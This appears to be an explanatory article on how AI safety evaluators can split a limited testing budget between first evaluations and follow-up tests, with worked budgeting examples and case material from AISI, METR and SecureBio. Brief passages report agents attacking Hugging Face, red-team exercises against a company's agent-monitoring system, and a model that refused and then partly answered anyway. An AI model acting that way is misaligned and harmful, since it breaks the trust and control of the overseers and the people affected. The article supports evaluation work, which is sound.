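# Dividing a limited AI safety-testing budget between first evaluations and follow-up tests

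## What is being divided, and why is there not enough of it?

AI safety evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, most often shortly before a company releases them. Evaluators give a system questions, tasks or staged situations and study what it does. Some work inside the companies that build the systems, others for governments, nonprofits or commercial testing firms. All have limited money, staff and time, so they have to decide how much to use on a first round of tests and how much to keep for follow-up tests based on the first results.

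In an illustrative case, an evaluator has 100 working days and a long list of systems to examine. A first examination takes five days, and a proper follow-up test of a worrying result takes ten. The evaluator could examine 20 systems and have no time left, or examine 14 and keep 30 days, which is enough for three follow-up tests. The same choice arises with only one system when the 20 examinations cover 20 different risks.

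An initial evaluation is a test that the evaluator plans before any results on the system exist. A follow-up evaluation is a test whose target or depth the evaluator chooses based on earlier results. The reserve is the capacity that the evaluator sets aside during the first round for follow-ups (the 30 days in the example). A flag is an unconfirmed first-round result that suggests a serious flaw. A clean result is a first-round result in which the evaluator observed no failure, though the system may still have a flaw.

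### Five uses of a follow-up

The obvious use of a follow-up test is to confirm a flag, because a fault in the test can produce one as easily as a fault in the system. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the costs of testing, gives an example from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents (systems that act over many steps, using tools). An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the benchmark's original version. If those tasks had measured a dangerous ability, that agent would have been flagged on more than a third of them.

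A test that finds nothing worrying can also need a follow-up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, and that the problem is worse for newer models. An agent that fails within the limit might succeed with ten times as much computing. The follow-up is then the same test with a higher limit. AISI has run some of its private cyber tasks this way, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

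Other results are inconclusive. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. On a set of nine protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers, and in some runs it refused and then supplied part of the solution anyway. One way to find out whether a model lacks an ability or is only refusing to use it is to test a version without the refusals. OpenAI supplied such a version of its next model, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The safeguarded model refused outright to design genetic sequences that evade DNA suppliers' screening. The version without refusals found a known, rather impractical method that beat one commercial screening program on a large majority of attempts.

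A fourth use is retesting after a fix, because the old result describes the model before the change. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the work as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on release.

Finally, an evaluator may need to investigate an incident or a new version. Incidents are unpredictable. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, spent part of 2026 investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports. New versions are more routine; SecureBio received two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 within one short assessment, and several of GPT-5.6 Sol.

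An evaluator can roughly forecast the number of flags, ambiguous results and suspicious clean results, because they come from its own first round of tests. Fixes and incidents are harder to forecast, because their timing depends on the developer and on when something goes wrong. A reserve that covers only the expected flags will therefore probably be too small.

### Capacity comes in units that do not convert

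Measuring the budget in working days is a simplification. Evaluators use at least four kinds of resources, and a plan that combines them into one budget can go badly wrong.

One thing being divided is the trial, a single run of a model on one task or prompt. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the number of trials is the number of tasks times the number of repetitions. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item, which requires one million calls for one model. He adds that such costs force evaluators to trade breadth of coverage against depth. The repetitions are hard to drop because models perform inconsistently. On τ-bench, an agent's performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the measure is consistent success over eight runs.

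Trials also vary enormously in price, so evaluators count tokens. AISI compared the time a human expert needs for a task with the tokens an agent uses on it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the relationship follows a power law, with agents using thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. One trial of a one-week task therefore costs about as much as a million trials of a one-minute task.

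Expert hours are another resource. Three SecureBio biologists with doctorates spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with GPT-5.5, looking for things the automated benchmarks would not catch. In early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The last unit is calendar days of access, the time during which a developer lets the evaluator use an unreleased model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. Use may also be limited during that time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share a single access point with other testers, with a cap on the number of requests.

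Evaluators can buy more tokens fairly easily, at least where no cap applies. Hiring experts takes longer, and money does not buy more days with a model that the developer is about to release. Tokens are also hard to convert into other resources. METR, for example, takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them, which it cannot use to pay salaries.

So the size of a reserve depends on whichever resource runs out first. If the evaluator has T tokens, H expert hours and D days of access left, and each follow-up needs t tokens, h hours and d days, the number of follow-ups it can run is

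n = min(T/t, H/h, D/d), rounded down.

As an illustration, suppose 2 billion tokens, 60 expert hours and 4 days of access remain, and each follow-up takes 100 million tokens, 20 hours and one full day on the access point. The tokens would cover 20 follow-ups and the days would cover four, but the experts can manage three. Doubling the token reserve would change nothing. (The formula assumes that follow-ups cannot share a day. If two can run side by side, the limit from access days is looser.)

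### False alarms and missed flaws

How many follow-up tests an evaluator will want depends on how often the first evaluations are wrong. A first evaluation can produce a false alarm, which flags a flaw the system does not have, or a missed flaw, which is a clean result on a system that has the flaw. Before testing, the evaluator has some belief about how likely the flaw is, called the prior probability. The evaluator then uses the test result to update this to a posterior probability.

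For illustration, suppose that one system in ten has a serious flaw, that the test flags 80% of flawed systems, and that it also flags 10% of sound ones. Among 100 systems, ten have the flaw; the test flags eight of them and misses two. The other 90 are sound, and the test flags nine of those. That makes 17 flags, of which eight are real:

P(flaw | flag) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.47.

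A flag from a fairly good test is thus slightly more likely to be wrong than right, because sound systems are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the flawed systems do. The flagged system has a 47% probability of being flawed, which is an awkward basis for delaying a release. If a second test has the same error rates, its errors are independent of the first test's, and it also flags the system, the probability of a flaw rises to about 88%. If the second test comes back clean, the probability falls to about 16%. Either result could reasonably change what a developer does next.

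The 83 clean results include the two flawed systems that the test missed, so the probability of a flaw after a clean result is about 2.4%, down from 10%. This figure depends heavily on the test catching 80% of flawed systems. If a tight token limit meant that it caught only 40%, the probability after a clean result would still be about 7%, and the first round would have achieved little. AISI's finding about fixed budgets matters because an evaluator who does not know what share of flaws a test misses cannot tell how much a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw.

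### What a reserve buys and what it costs

Spending on first evaluations widens coverage, but the evaluator commits it before seeing any results. Holding some of the budget in reserve lets the evaluator choose follow-up tests based on those results, though the reserve may go unused or be spent too late to matter.

If the same error rates apply in the 100-day example, an evaluator who examines all 20 systems can expect an average of 3.4 flags, 1.6 real and 1.8 false, and has no days left to find out which are real. An evaluator who examines 14 systems can expect 2.4 flags, 1.1 real and 1.3 false, and has time to check three. But this leaves six systems unexamined, which on average include 0.6 flawed ones.

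The reserve may turn out too large or too small even if it covers the average number of flags. If results on different systems are independent, the 14 examinations have about a 7% chance of producing no flags and about a 20% chance of producing four or more. With no flags, there would be nothing for the 30 days to confirm, though they could still be used for deeper tests of clean results. Four or more flags would need more than 30 days. Whether 30 days is the right number depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm, which the example doesn't specify.

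France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision their work will inform and what results would change the next step. It then recommends light testing to see whether any signals justify deeper testing. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice, giving the order of light and deeper testing but not their relative size.

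Saving time for follow-up tests at the end of an access window is risky in practice, because the last days are the first to be lost if the window shrinks. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, the two sides agreed on five business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received only four days. An evaluator who had reserved the fifth day for follow-ups would not have been able to run them.

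Late results still have some value. For the pre-release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched off its content filters so that SecureBio could test the underlying model. SecureBio measured the model's biological safeguards only after OpenAI had released it to a limited set of trusted organisations. With its safeguards on, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90%. A developer can tighten its filters in response to such a result, but the result comes too late to inform the decision to give the first users access.

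### How scarce testing capacity is in 2026

The shortage of time is the easiest to see. The Astra assessment lasted four business days, but under AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so the standard comes from people who want longer access, but other testimony also suggests that time is short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and some testers told Axios that they now have days instead of the weeks they used to get. Exact figures are rare. The Astra figure is public because SecureBio's policy is to disclose its access window in every assessment.

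Some evaluators get far more than a week with an unreleased model. In November 2026, Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But this arrangement ties up six specialists at one company.

Computing costs have risen as tests have moved from questions to long tasks. AISI says some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, so each wasted trial costs more. It has built a tool, optstop, that ends runs early once an estimate is precise enough. The best public record of dollar costs is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents on common tests. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or under two dollars a run, covering nine models and nine benchmarks with only one pass over each combination. *AI evals are becoming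 the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight passes, which would give some idea of reliability, would cost about $320,000.

The same article gives a reason to doubt that evaluators can simply use less computing in the first round. Researchers have cut the computing for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Both figures are for ranking models. Finding a rare dangerous failure is harder, so the possible reduction for safety evaluations may well be smaller.

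Test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using real, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Information about one such vulnerability costs $50,000 to $100,000.

Staff seem to be scarcer than funding, at least at METR. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that the constraint was talent and not money, Business Standard reports. METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a lot for an organisation of its size. It had about 35 employees when Barnes spoke to Business Insider, and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR's list of updates gives an idea of what a staff of that size can produce. Between January and early November 2026, it shows two summaries of pre-deployment evaluations, four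 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two exercises in attacking companies' monitoring systems, alongside research and policy work. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Academic groups, government institutes and journalists who try to test frontier agents independently tend to run out of money before they reach technical limits, according to the article on evaluation costs. It makes sense for them to hold some money in reserve. METR's position is unusual, and it would do better to keep some staff time free. SecureBio, which had four days on Astra, was short of calendar time.

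## How much capacity should be held back?

An evaluator has to decide how much capacity to reserve before it knows how many flags the first round will produce. Operations researchers call this a two-stage decision with recourse, in which a planner commits some resources now and the rest after some of the uncertainty is resolved. They have worked on such problems since the 1950s, mostly for factories, warehouses and shops. Their methods carry over to testing fairly well, but one complication is that running more first tests also creates more demand for follow-ups.

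### Committing now and correcting later

Suppose the evaluator has B days, where days stand for whichever resource will run out first. A first test takes c₁ days and a follow-up takes c₂. The evaluator chooses the number of first tests, n, before knowing how many flags, D, they will produce. The remaining days are its reserve, R = B − c₁n. Once it knows D, the evaluator can decide how to use the reserve. It follows up as many flags as R allows, then advises on which systems are fit for release.

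*Linear Programming Under Uncertainty* (Dantzig, 1955) gave this structure its general form by dividing a plan into stages. The planner has to fix only the first-stage quantities in advance, because the later ones depend on what the planner did earlier and on random demand. Dantzig also assumed that some workable choice remains whatever the planner does first. For testing, this means that the evaluator must be free to leave some flags unresolved. An evaluator that has promised to check every flag has no workable choice left if it gets seven flags and has money to check only four.

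Planning for the average is a tempting shortcut that can raise expected costs. In an example from the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, a gas company decides how much gas to buy and store this year before it knows how cold next winter will be. Next winter's customers will need 100, 150 or 180 units, each with a probability of one third, and gas will cost more in a colder winter. If the company stores enough for average demand, about 143 units, its expected cost over the two years is $1,479. If it stores 100 and buys the rest once it knows the weather, the expected cost is $1,400. The $79 difference, called the value of the stochastic solution, is the extra expected cost of treating an uncertain quantity as if it were its average. Madansky (1960), in *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty*, examined both this shortcut and the opposite one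 of replacing uncertain quantities with pessimistic estimates. Evaluators could easily take either shortcut when deciding how much capacity to hold back.

### Working backwards from the release decision

The value of a reserve depends on what the evaluator will do with it, so the calculation starts with the final decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) set out this method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* for decisions in which someone can pay for information before acting. They call it backwards induction, or "averaging out and folding back". For each possible result of an experiment, the decision maker works out the best action and its value. Averaging those values over the possible results gives the value of the experiment. The decision maker then picks the best experiment, or none if that is the better choice.

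Their example is an electronic component that has a 30% chance of needing adjustment and can be checked with an expensive, fallible test. After a reassuring result, which has a 55% chance, the best action is to install the component as it is, with a value of 85 on their scale. After a worrying result, the best action is to adjust it, with a value of 65. Testing is therefore worth 0.55 × 85 + 0.45 × 65 = 76, but adjusting the component without testing is worth 82. The test isn't worth running, even though its result would determine what to do next.

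The same steps work for a flagged AI system. With the error rates of the earlier illustration (80% of flawed systems flagged, and 10% of sound ones), a flagged system has a 47% chance of a flaw. Suppose that releasing a flawed system and holding back a sound one each cause a loss of 10 units. Without a follow-up, the expected loss is 4.7 from releasing the system and 5.3 from holding it back, so the developer releases it. With a second, independent test that has the same error rates, the developer holds the system back if it is flagged again and releases it otherwise. The expected loss is then 0.94 from flawed systems that pass the second test plus 0.53 from sound ones that fail it, or 1.47 in total. The follow-up is worth 4.7 − 1.47, or about 3.2 units. This is the value of information, the expected reduction in loss from deciding after a test instead of before it.

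On a system with a clean first result, the same follow-up would be worth nothing at these costs, because even a flag on the second test would leave the chance of a flaw at 16%, and the developer would still release. (Other costs, or a deeper second test, can make clean results worth pursuing.)

Moving one step further back, the evaluator can now price a whole plan. If all flags look alike, each follow-up is worth the same, and the value of a plan is proportional to the number of flags that it resolves. That number is the smaller of D and the number of follow-ups the reserve can pay for, m = R/c₂, rounded down. So the evaluator chooses n to maximise

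E[min(D, m)],

the average of min(D, m) over all the values that D might take.

### The newsvendor rule

There is a well-known shortcut for a simpler version of this problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, without knowing how many customers will come, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. Each paper too few loses a sale (the shortage cost), and each paper too many wastes its purchase price (the surplus cost). A reserve of follow-up tests resembles the pile of papers, with flags as the customers. The rule is to hold the smallest reserve R for which

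P(demand ≤ R) ≥ shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive the rule one newspaper at a time. If a customer wants the extra newspaper, the vendor avoids a shortage; otherwise it is surplus. It is worth buying as long as the probability that it sells times the shortage cost is at least the probability that it doesn't sell times the surplus cost. Each additional newspaper is less likely to sell, so the vendor stops when the next one no longer meets this condition. Reveliotis proves in *Optimal order sizing for the newsvendor model with discrete demand* that the rule holds when demand comes in whole numbers, as flags do.

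Notes from the University of Iowa formulate the same problem as a two-stage program with recourse and work through an example. An item costs 50, sells for 100 and can be salvaged for 20 if nobody buys it. The shortage cost is therefore 50 and the surplus cost 30, so the ratio is 50/80, or 0.625. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150, the best stock is 112.5, which earns an expected 4,062.50. Stocking the average demand of 100 earns an expected 4,000. Planning for the average loses about 1.5% of the best expected profit, a much smaller share than in the gas example.

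The newsvendor rule is only approximate for a testing reserve because it assumes that demand doesn't depend on how many papers the vendor buys. An evaluator's flags come from its own first tests, which it pays for from the same budget as the follow-ups. Each additional follow-up therefore reduces n, the number of first tests, and with it the number of flags to follow up.

Specialists call this decision-dependent uncertainty. Abtahi, Rahimian and Khademi (2026) explain in *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* that classical two-stage models assume the first decision does not affect the probabilities, whereas in decision-dependent problems it can change either the probabilities or when the uncertainty resolves. Such models can be difficult to solve in general. *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025)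 covers a more manageable group, in which the first decision picks one distribution from a finite list. The testing problem belongs to that group because each n has its own distribution of flags, and a budget of 100 days allows only a few dozen values of n, so the evaluator can try them all.

### A 100-day budget, worked in full

For illustration, let the budget be 100 days, a first test three days and a follow-up five. One system in ten is again flawed and the error rates are the same, so the share of systems that the first test flags is

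q = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17.

Assume also that flags on different systems are independent, that all of them are equally worth following up, and that the evaluator cannot put unused reserve to any other use. The number of flags from n first tests then follows a binomial distribution:

P(D = k) = C(n, k) × 0.17ᵏ × 0.83ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of n.

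Take 25 first tests, which use 75 days and leave 25 for five follow-ups. The chance of no flags is 0.83²⁵, or 0.0095. The chances of one, two, three and four flags are 0.0486, 0.1193, 0.1874 and 0.2111. Together these make 0.5759, which leaves 0.4241 for five flags or more. With five or more flags the evaluator resolves five; with fewer, it resolves them all. The expected number resolved is therefore

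1 × 0.0486 + 2 × 0.1193 + 3 × 0.1874 + 4 × 0.2111 + 5 × 0.4241 = 3.81.

Counting unused follow-ups checks the arithmetic. The average number unused is the sum of the chances of having at most zero, one, two, three and four flags, which is 0.0095 + 0.0580 + 0.1774 + 0.3648 + 0.5759 = 1.19. That leaves an average of 5 − 1.19 = 3.81 used, as before. The same calculation for other splits gives the following results.

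| First tests | Follow-ups affordable | Days used | Average flags | Chance that the reserve covers every flag | Expected flags resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0 | 99 | 5.61 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 100 | 5.10 | 9% | 1.97 |
| 28 | 3 | 99 | 4.76 | 28% | 2.84 |
| 26 | 4 | 98 | 4.42 | 54% | 3.45 |
| 25 | 5 | 100 | 4.25 | 76% | 3.81 |
| 23 | 6 | 99 | 3.91 | 92% | 3.78 |
| 21 | 7 | 98 | 3.57 | 98% | 3.55 |
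| 20 | 8 | 100 | 3.40 | 99.7% | 3.40 |

The best reserve is 25 days, a quarter of the budget. With that reserve, the evaluator still has about a one-in-four chance of getting more flags than it can follow up, and on average about six of the 25 days go unused. Eliminating either problem would worsen the other enough to make the plan worse overall.

Holding back five days too many lowers the number of flags only slightly, from 3.81 to 3.78, while holding back five too few lowers it by a third of a flag. Part of that larger drop comes from rounding, because 26 first tests and four follow-ups leave two days unused. But even if those two days could cover two-thirds of a first test, the number would rise only to about 3.49. At least with these numbers, an evaluator who is unsure how many days to hold back would do better to choose the larger amount.

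Both of the shortcuts that Madansky discussed do worse. If every first test produced exactly 0.17 flags, each would take 3 + 0.17 × 5 = 3.85 days including its share of follow-ups, and the budget would cover 25.97 of them. An evaluator planning for the average would probably round this to 26, have time for four follow-ups, and resolve 3.45 flags on average. Rounding down to 25 would give the right answer, but only by luck. A pessimistic evaluator who required a 95% chance of covering every flag would run 21 first tests, hold back time for seven follow-ups, and resolve 3.55 flags on average.

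The newsvendor rule leads to the right answer, 25 first tests and five follow-ups, but only after some back and forth. Reserving one follow-up too few leaves one flag unresolved. Reserving one too many wastes five days, enough for 5/3 of a first test, which would have produced 5/3 × 0.17 = 0.28 flags, with capacity free to resolve them. The critical ratio is therefore 1/(1 + 0.28), or about 0.78. With 25 first tests, five follow-ups cover demand with a probability of 0.76, just below the ratio, so the rule gives six. But 25 first tests and six follow-ups would take 105 days, and only 100 are available. If the evaluator cuts the first round to 23 to make room for the sixth follow-up, the number of flags drops, so five follow-ups now cover demand with a probability of 0.82 and the sixth is no longer needed. The evaluator can then settle on 24 first tests and five follow-ups, which take 97 days,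 and use the remaining three days for a 25th first test. For a budget this small, calculating the whole table is quicker.

### Changing the assumptions one at a time

The quarter held in reserve depends heavily on the price of a follow-up. If everything else stays as it was, the best splits are these:

| Days per follow-up | First tests | Follow-ups affordable | Reserve in days | Expected flags resolved |
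|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 8 | 16 | 4.70 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 2.99 |
| 20 | 13 | 3 | 60 | 1.97 |

As follow-ups take longer, the evaluator should set aside more days, even though those days will cover fewer follow-ups. In safety testing, a follow-up may take a specialist three weeks when the first test was an automated run, so the lower rows of the table are quite plausible. A fixed rule such as "keep back a quarter" would be badly wrong for an evaluator whose follow-ups take that long.

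The false-alarm rate matters less. If the first test flags only 5% of sound systems, the overall flag rate falls to 12.5%, and the best reserve stays at 25 days. If it flags 20% of them, the overall flag rate rises to 26%, and the best plan is 21 first tests and seven follow-ups, a reserve of 35 days. The expected number of flags resolved rises from 3.81 to 5.20, but more of those flags are false. With follow-ups that always give the right answer, the evaluator would confirm an average of 1.92 real flaws at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 1.80 at 10% and 1.60 at 20%. The number of resolved flags is therefore a sensible basis for splitting the budget once a test has been chosen, but a bad one for choosing the test.

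The answer changes much more depending on what happens to systems with unresolved flags. The calculation so far gives those flags no weight, which is right if the developer releases the systems anyway. That was the better choice in the cost example, because releasing a flawed system was counted as no worse than holding back a sound one. If releasing a flawed system is more than 9/8 as bad, it becomes better to hold back every system with an unresolved flag. Most people would put the ratio well above 9/8 for a dangerous system.

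Under a rule that blocks every unresolved flag, a first test prevents harm without any follow-up. What the follow-up does is free the sound systems that the first test flagged by mistake. Let h be the cost of releasing a flawed system, measured in wrongly blocked sound ones, and suppose that untested systems go out as usual and that follow-ups are always right. Each first test then brings an average benefit of 0.08h and does 0.09 of damage, and each resolved flag recovers 9/17, the share of flags that are false. The total value of a plan is

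(0.08h − 0.09) × n + (9/17) × E[min(D, m)].

If h is 3, the best reserve is still 25 days. If h is 5, it falls to 10 days, enough for two follow-ups. Above about 5.5, the evaluator should hold nothing back and run 33 first tests. The more harm a missed flaw does, the smaller the reserve should be, because the rule already blocks flagged systems, and only systems that are untested or passed the first test can still do harm. In practice, a developer may not accept a block based on an unconfirmed flag, and then the original calculation applies again.

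The last assumption to relax is that unused reserve is wasted. In the Iowa example, the salvage value of 20 makes overstocking safer. Without it, the critical ratio would be 0.5 and the best stock would be 100 instead of 112.5. An evaluator can similarly use leftover days for more first tests and for follow-ups to any flags they produce. The plan of 25 first tests then resolves 3.94 flags on average. Starting with 23 resolves 4.12, and starting with 20, which holds back 40 days, resolves 4.19. Starting with fewer than 20 adds almost nothing, because testing systems one at a time and following up each flag immediately also resolves 4.19.

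The reserve should therefore be larger if unused days can go back to first tests than if they expire. Returning unused days also yields an extra 0.38 flags from the same 100 days, more than any adjustment to the fixed split. But the evaluator has to be able to start new first tests late in the process. SecureBio, which lost one of its five planned days with OpenAI's Astra, could not have counted on having time for that.

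### When the flag rate itself is uncertain

All these figures are based on a known flag rate of 17%. Even at that rate, the number of flags from 25 first tests varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. When an evaluator uses a new test on a new generation of systems, the true rate may also differ from 17%.

The two kinds of uncertainty behave differently as the first round grows. If q is the unknown flag rate, the variance of the number of flags is

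Var(D) = n × E[q(1 − q)] + n² × Var(q).

The first term comes from chance and grows in proportion to n, so its standard deviation shrinks relative to the number of flags as the evaluator runs more tests. The second comes from not knowing the rate. It grows with the square of n, so its standard deviation stays the same size relative to the number of flags. Testing more systems does nothing to average it away. (Flags that tend to arrive together, for instance because several systems share a flaw, spread out demand in much the same way.)

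Suppose the evaluator thinks that the rate is either 8% or 26%, with equal probability. The average is still 17%, and so the expected number of flags from 25 tests is still 4.25. But the variance rises from 3.5 to 8.4, of which 5.1 comes from the unknown rate. The chance of more than five flags goes up from 24% to 34%. To find the best split, the evaluator calculates the expected number of resolved flags under each rate and takes the average:

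| First tests | Follow-ups affordable | Resolved if the rate is 8% | Resolved if the rate is 26% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 4 | 2.01 | 3.91 | 2.96 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.98 | 4.71 | 3.35 |
| 23 | 6 | 1.84 | 5.16 | 3.50 |
| 21 | 7 | 1.68 | 5.20 | 3.44 |

Greater uncertainty raises the best reserve from 25 days to 30, because a shortage is much worse than a surplus in this example. If a follow-up took more than about 18 days, the critical ratio would fall below one half, and greater uncertainty would tend to lower the best reserve.

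The evaluator could also try to learn the flag rate before deciding how many first tests to run. If it knew the rate was 8%, it would run 26 first tests and resolve 2.01 flags; at 26%, it would run 21 and resolve 5.20. The average is 3.60, only 0.10 more than the best plan achieves without that knowledge. Two or three extra days of budget would bring about the same gain, so a separate pilot study would have to use very little of the budget. Abtahi and colleagues, whose planner can pay to narrow the uncertainty about customers' demand, likewise find that learning is most valuable when the initial uncertainty is high and the learning is effective and cheap. Here the initial uncertainty is fairly high, but knowing the rate adds little because a 23-test plan works tolerably well at either rate.

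Past results are a cheaper source of information about the flag rate. For yes-or-no processes with an unknown rate, Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the decision maker's belief with a beta distribution, which behaves like a record of earlier trials. The count of future events then follows what they call a beta-binomial distribution. If the evaluator's 17% estimate carries the weight of 100 earlier tests, uncertainty about the rate adds only 0.9 to the variance of the number of flags from 25 new tests. If it carries the weight of ten, it adds 8.0, more than twice what chance contributes. Evaluators can therefore plan with much more confidence if they record how often each test raises a flag and how many of those flags turn out to be real. The record has to come from similar systems, because a flag rate measured on last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's.

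### Existing models for AI audits

No published paper appears to calculate how much of an AI safety audit budget to hold back for follow-up tests. Several come close, but each leaves out a different part of the problem.

Some methods fix the size of the first round by convention. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a two-stage audit of AI outputs in which people first check a small pilot sample from each group of outputs, ten per group in the experiments. They use the pilot to estimate how much accuracy varies within each group, then spend the rest of the budget mainly on groups that are large or variable. The method determines how to allocate the second-stage checks, but the pilot size is chosen beforehand. The audit also aims to produce an accurate overall estimate, not to resolve individual flags.

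*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the first round when evaluators are collecting people's preferences between AI outputs. The screening budget for each type of prompt grows with the logarithm of the number of types, and the evaluator keeps only a fraction of the types for the second stage. In the paper's experiments, this beat spreading the same budget proportionally when the differences were concentrated in a few types of prompt. It did worse when the differences were spread thinly, because the screening used up judgments without narrowing the search. The same problem could affect the 100-day example, which assumes that the evaluator can learn something from a first test about where to look next.

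In the closest work on safety tests, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a shallow round of testing leaves some prompts unresolved, and a ranking determines which of them get deep evaluation, with up to 150 runs per prompt on one benchmark. The experiments compare rankings at several deep-evaluation budgets but do not test how much of a total budget should go to the shallow round. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) starts from a single fixed budget of trials for testing agents, but its method chooses each trial based on the earlier ones, so there is no reserve to size. This method resembles an extreme version of the returnable reserve. Its advantage over uniform testing shrinks as the budget approaches the size of the whole test set.

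Outside AI testing, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, do split one budget between two activities. They study programmes such as social aid and landmine clearance, which have a risk score for every person or place and can pay to verify some of them before handing out the resource. The best plan gives the resource directly to everyone above a certain risk, verifies those just below, and leaves out the rest. When verification is the cheaper activity and the budget is large enough, the cutoff is

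1 − (cost of verifying one case / cost of serving one case).

If verification costs a fifth as much as the aid itself, for example, anyone with a risk above 80% should get the aid without verification. An equally simple formula for AI evaluators is hard to derive from the paper because it assumes that the first round is free, since the risk scores already exist, and that verification never makes a mistake. The paper leaves imperfect verification to future work.

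Two other papers estimate the value of follow-up studies but take the initial studies as given. One of them, *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026), calculates a break-even cost, the highest cost at which a further study of a policy is still worth running given the results so far, and uses it to decide which studies to fund from a fixed research budget. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, the median break-even cost was about $3,500 and the mean was $310,000, so a few follow-ups accounted for most of the value. If the value of resolving flags from AI evaluations is similarly uneven, the weakest assumption in the 100-day example is that every flag is equally worth resolving. An evaluator who could identify the most valuable flags might need a smaller reserve.

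*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the value of information to AI projects inside companies. A pilot can be worth no more than the value of perfect information, and the information it would produce must be worth more than the pilot costs, unless there is an independent reason to run it. The demonstrations use invented cases, and the method judges each pilot separately. An evaluator could use it to decide whether a given follow-up is worth five days, but not to estimate how many such follow-ups to expect, and the size of the reserve depends on that number.

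## How do correlated results change the reserve?

The 100-day example treated every result as independent, but systems that share a base model or training data can fail together, and a single follow-up can sometimes settle the question for all of them. A follow-up may also miss the same problems as the first test, and ten runs of one task usually reveal less than one run of each of ten tasks. Some of these correlations increase the reserve needed and others reduce it, so an evaluator has to estimate them separately.

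### Flags that arrive together

Developers build many AI systems on a small number of base models. A fault in one base model can spread to every application that depends on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. An evaluator that tests 25 related systems might therefore flag two in one round and a dozen in the next.

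Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared flaw that raises the flag rate from 10% to 45%. The average flag rate is still 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 17%, and the other assumptions are unchanged, including that each flag needs its own follow-up. The evaluator can compare plans by averaging each plan's outcome over the two rates, as with an uncertain flag rate.

Take the old best plan of 25 first tests and five follow-ups. At a rate of 10%, the chances of at most zero, one, two, three and four flags are 0.0718, 0.2712, 0.5371, 0.7636 and 0.9020. They add up to 2.55, the average number of unused follow-ups, so the evaluator resolves 5 − 2.55 = 2.45 flags. At 45% there are almost always five flags or more, and it resolves 5.00. The average is

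0.8 × 2.45 + 0.2 × 5.00 = 2.96.

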